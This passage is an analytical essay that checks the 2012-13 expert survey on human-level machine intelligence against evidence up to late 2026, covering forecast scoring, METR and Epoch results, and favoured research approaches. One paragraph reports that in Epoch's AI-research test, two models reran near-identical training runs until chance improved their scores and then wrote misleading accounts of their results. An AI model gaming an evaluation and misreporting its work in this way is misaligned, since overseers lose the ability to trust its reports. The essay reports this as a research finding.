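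A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compared AI researchers to bakers. The participant argued that making excellent cakes doesn't make someone an expert on the future of the cake industry or on cake's effects on health, and that a person with a background in forecasting might do better. Someone replied that other people may well understand the cake industry better than bakers do, but that it was hard to say who those people would be for AI, and that AI researchers had important information nobody else had. Another participant thought that there were no good experts on predicting AI, and that forecasting specialists would know too little about the subject to be useful.

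Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a good record on questions that have since been settled, but its forecasts for AGI have not been much of an improvement on asking researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date moved 37 years closer in six years, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Its definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others, so its dates are not directly comparable with the survey's. Skill at predicting familiar events such as elections may not help much with an event that has never happened before.

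Muehlhauser accepted that we should expect experts to be bad at forecasting HLMI, but he still thought their answers contained some information, because they could have agreed that it was at least a century away and did not. He noticed that simple projections of computing power gave similar dates, but he did not count this as independent support, because many of the experts probably knew of such projections by the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. When he persuaded people that part of their reasoning was wrong, their dates rarely changed, so their stated reasons may not have produced those dates. He concluded that we know "very little" about when HLMI will arrive.

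Grace and colleagues point out that when researchers give very different dates, few of them can be close to the truth. The average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, and the large effects of question wording show that researchers' answers contain some of these. Grace and colleagues nonetheless rank AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. That is reasonable, since researchers know something relevant and nobody has found a clearly better group, but it doesn't mean their forecasts are reliable.

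### What the years to 2026 can test

HLMI did not exist by 2022, the pooled median year by which respondents gave it a 10% chance of existing. That is consistent with the forecast, since someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

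| Chance given to HLMI by 2022 | Score, since HLMI did not exist | Score if HLMI had existed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The 10% forecast scores 0.01, which is almost as good as a perfect 0. A sceptic who had said 1% would have scored slightly better, but the difference is too small to show who understood AI better. If you had trusted the survey and the sceptic equally in 2013, you would now favour the sceptic by only 52 to 48, because the absence of HLMI in 2022 was 90% likely according to the survey and 99% likely according to the sceptic.

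We would need many such forecasts to show that 10% was too high. If a forecaster gave each of thirty unrelated events a 10% chance and none happened, we would have good reason to doubt the forecasts, because this would occur only about 4% of the time if they were right. The survey's 170 responses are all about the same event, so they cannot provide this kind of test.

Some individual respondents have done much worse than the median. Hiroshi Yamakawa expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025. The two top-cited authors who answered only after a personal appeal gave average dates of 2025 for a 50% chance and 2030 for a 90% chance. Someone with those dates whose probability rose steadily between them would have given HLMI a 58% chance by 2026, for a score of 0.34. Someone matching the TOP100 medians would have given it 13%, for a score of 0.02.

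The pooled medians can also show how much the passing years should change a forecast. Treat them as one person's answers, with a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040, and assume that her probability rises steadily between those dates. It goes up 40 points in 18 years, or about 2.2 points a year, and reaches about 19% in 2026. If HLMI has not arrived by then, she can rule out that 19%. Of the remaining 81%, 31 points fall between 2026 and 2040, so her chance of HLMI by 2040 is now 31 divided by 81, or about 38%. The same method works for the TOP100 medians:

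| | Pooled medians | TOP100 medians |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2026 | 19% | 13% |
| Chance by 2040, before any waiting | 50% | 35% |
| Chance by 2040, given none by 2026 | 38% | 25% |
| New 50% year, given none by 2026 | 2048 | 2053 |

This calculation is only an illustration. The medians are not one person's answers, and nobody's real probabilities rise in straight lines. More importantly, the calculation takes into account only that HLMI did not exist in December 2026. It ignores what AI could do by then, which might well have led a respondent to move her date earlier.

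The first deadline in Etzioni's survey, "in the next 10 years", has also passed. That period ended in March 2026 without superintelligence as he defined it. None of the 80 Fellows had chosen this answer, so they were all right. But the result does not favour either survey, because someone matching the earlier survey's pooled medians would have given superintelligence only a 3% or 4% chance by then, on the same assumption of steadily rising probabilities. The Fellows' answers also cannot be scored properly, because they gave no probabilities.

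AI researchers have made other predictions that are easier to check, and at least one gave a date that was far too late. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them when AI would solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by about 2050. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson already counted solving Millennium Problems among the things AI could do.

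Experts surveyed in 2025 disagreed sharply about the same milestone. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If AI solves one by then, the squared-error scores for these forecasts will be 0.04 and 0.49, a much larger difference than the 2022 date can produce.

The respondents in 2023 also got the order wrong. They expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, about three years before they expected AI to solve such a mathematical problem. AI solved one while it still lacked many ordinary abilities. This missed milestone is evidence against the common suspicion that researchers' errors are always optimistic, though it doesn't prove that they are too cautious about everything.

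### How near AI was to HLMI in late 2026

Aaronson complained that people dismiss each achievement as soon as AI reaches it and then demand another. The definition of HLMI offers some protection from this because Müller and Bostrom set it in 2012 . Proving a famous conjecture is far beyond a typical mathematician, but mathematics is one profession, and the definition requires ordinary competence in most professions.

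In 2015, Muehlhauser expected this kind of unevenness. He suggested a stricter definition of HLMI, under which a machine must match the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He thought that by the time a machine could do the last of these occupations, it would probably be vastly better than people at many of the others. AI in 2026 looks a lot like a machine on the way to that point, though we can't tell from this how far it still has to go.

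The strongest evidence that high-level machine intelligence is close comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete had been doubling every four months on METR's original measure. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, where the results were less impressive. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

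Many professions involve this sort of judgement. A computer can rarely mark a head teacher's or social worker's decisions right or wrong. But typical members of these professions make plenty of poor judgements too, and to meet the definition, a machine only has to match them. METR's staff might also reject most tests that an ordinary programmer designed.

Researchers have tested AI more closely on AI research than on any other profession, because machines that could do it might speed up everything else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, asked two leading models to invent a new training method. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised processors and no internet access. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes.

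The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, then wrote misleading accounts of their results. Newer models that seemed to have memorised the human paper did better but did not fully match its result. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but added that progress had been exceptionally fast.

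This is good evidence against full automation of AI research, but weaker evidence about HLMI, because the models had to equal a published discovery, and many competent researchers would have failed to do so with the same resources. The misleading reports matter more for HLMI, since an employer could not leave a typical job to a worker whose every result needed checking.

AI seems to be helping human researchers a great deal. METR spent three months inside Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,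 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain how to interpret that evidence. The estimate is compatible with Epoch's result, since a tool can double a profession's output long before it can do the job alone.

Machines fell short of HLMI most clearly in physical work. The AI researcher Ege Erdil expected that during 2027 AI would be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If that was still a prediction in November 2026, machines were not about to replace typical nurses or bricklayers. They were much closer to doing office work. But even there, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects very rapid progress, called it "totally wrong" to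 think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. So HLMI did not exist in December 2026 on any natural reading of "most human professions", although the answer would be less clear if the phrase covered only desk work.

Forecasts of what comes next vary, but the prominent ones are no later than the survey's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicted AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. If superintelligence in Etzioni's sense arrived by then, the six Fellows who chose "10–25 years" would be right and the other 74 wrong, since that period runs to March 2041.

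Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, the same year as the pooled median for HLMI. Full automation is a harder target than HLMI, which requires AI to handle only most professions, so even Erdil, the more cautious of the two, would probably expect HLMI before 2040.

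These forecasts have the same weaknesses as the survey. Patel and the two debaters think about AI for a living and were not randomly sampled. Patel's view had also moved by several years in about three months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of spring 2026, the median expert still did not expect a demanding form of AGI until 2050, though many of that year's most striking results in mathematics came after the survey. Recent events show at most that 2040 no longer looks like an enthusiast's date, as Etzioni could plausibly suggest it was in 2016.

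### Which research approaches the respondents backed

The survey also produced a set of predictions about how HLMI would come about, and for these the evidence of the past decade is more useful. Respondents could choose several research approaches, and these were the most popular:

| Research approach | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
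| Algorithms drawn from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |

The great advances since the survey have come from artificial neural networks, trained on very large datasets with ever more computing power. These three ranked fourth to sixth among respondents' choices. The three approaches above them aimed to learn from how minds and brains work, or to build a system out of separate parts that imitate mental abilities. More than 60% of respondents did not choose neural networks, although one had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in autumn 2012, just before the first invitations went out.

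The ranking makes the respondents look like slightly worse forecasters than they were. Only about 14 more of them chose cognitive science than neural networks, and a third said the answer might be something nobody had thought of yet. The combination of neural networks, data and hardware mattered in the end, but Müller and Bostrom did not publish how many people chose all three. It cannot have been more than 35.5%, the share who chose datasets.

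In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how AI progress would have differed if the past decade, almost exactly the period since the earlier survey, had brought only half as much of each of five inputs: reductions in the cost of computing, training data, funding, researcher effort and progress in algorithms. The researchers thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI progress the most, and that less researcher effort and less progress in algorithms would have mattered least, although all five inputs seemed important. Estimates varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question. The answers support the choice of hardware and data in the earlier survey, but they don't show that the more popular choice, cognitive science, was wrong, because it was not on the list.

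The forecast about cognitive science may still be right. The survey was about HLMI, which does not exist yet, and cognitive science could still help with whatever today's systems lack. Anyone who thinks neural networks will stall short of HLMI can regard the question as open.

In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while nobody in TOP100 did. So far the top-cited authors have been right, since copying brains has played no real part in the progress of AI. This is weak evidence against the idea that the AGI group gave earlier dates because it better understood how to reach general intelligence. But the top-cited authors showed no special insight into what would work either, because their answers on neural networks, hardware and data did not differ significantly from the rest.

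Armstrong and colleagues thought whole brain emulation was one of the few routes to AI for which someone had argued convincingly that hard work would be enough. By their standards, this made it one of the easiest routes to forecast. Progress came by a different route, so a careful timetable for emulation would have been little help in predicting when AI would arrive.

A respondent could also give the right date while being wrong about the method. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches respondents chose and the years they gave, so the survey results give no reason to trust the dates from those who chose neural networks more than those from respondents who chose cognitive science. The respondents' technical knowledge may therefore have had little influence on their dates.
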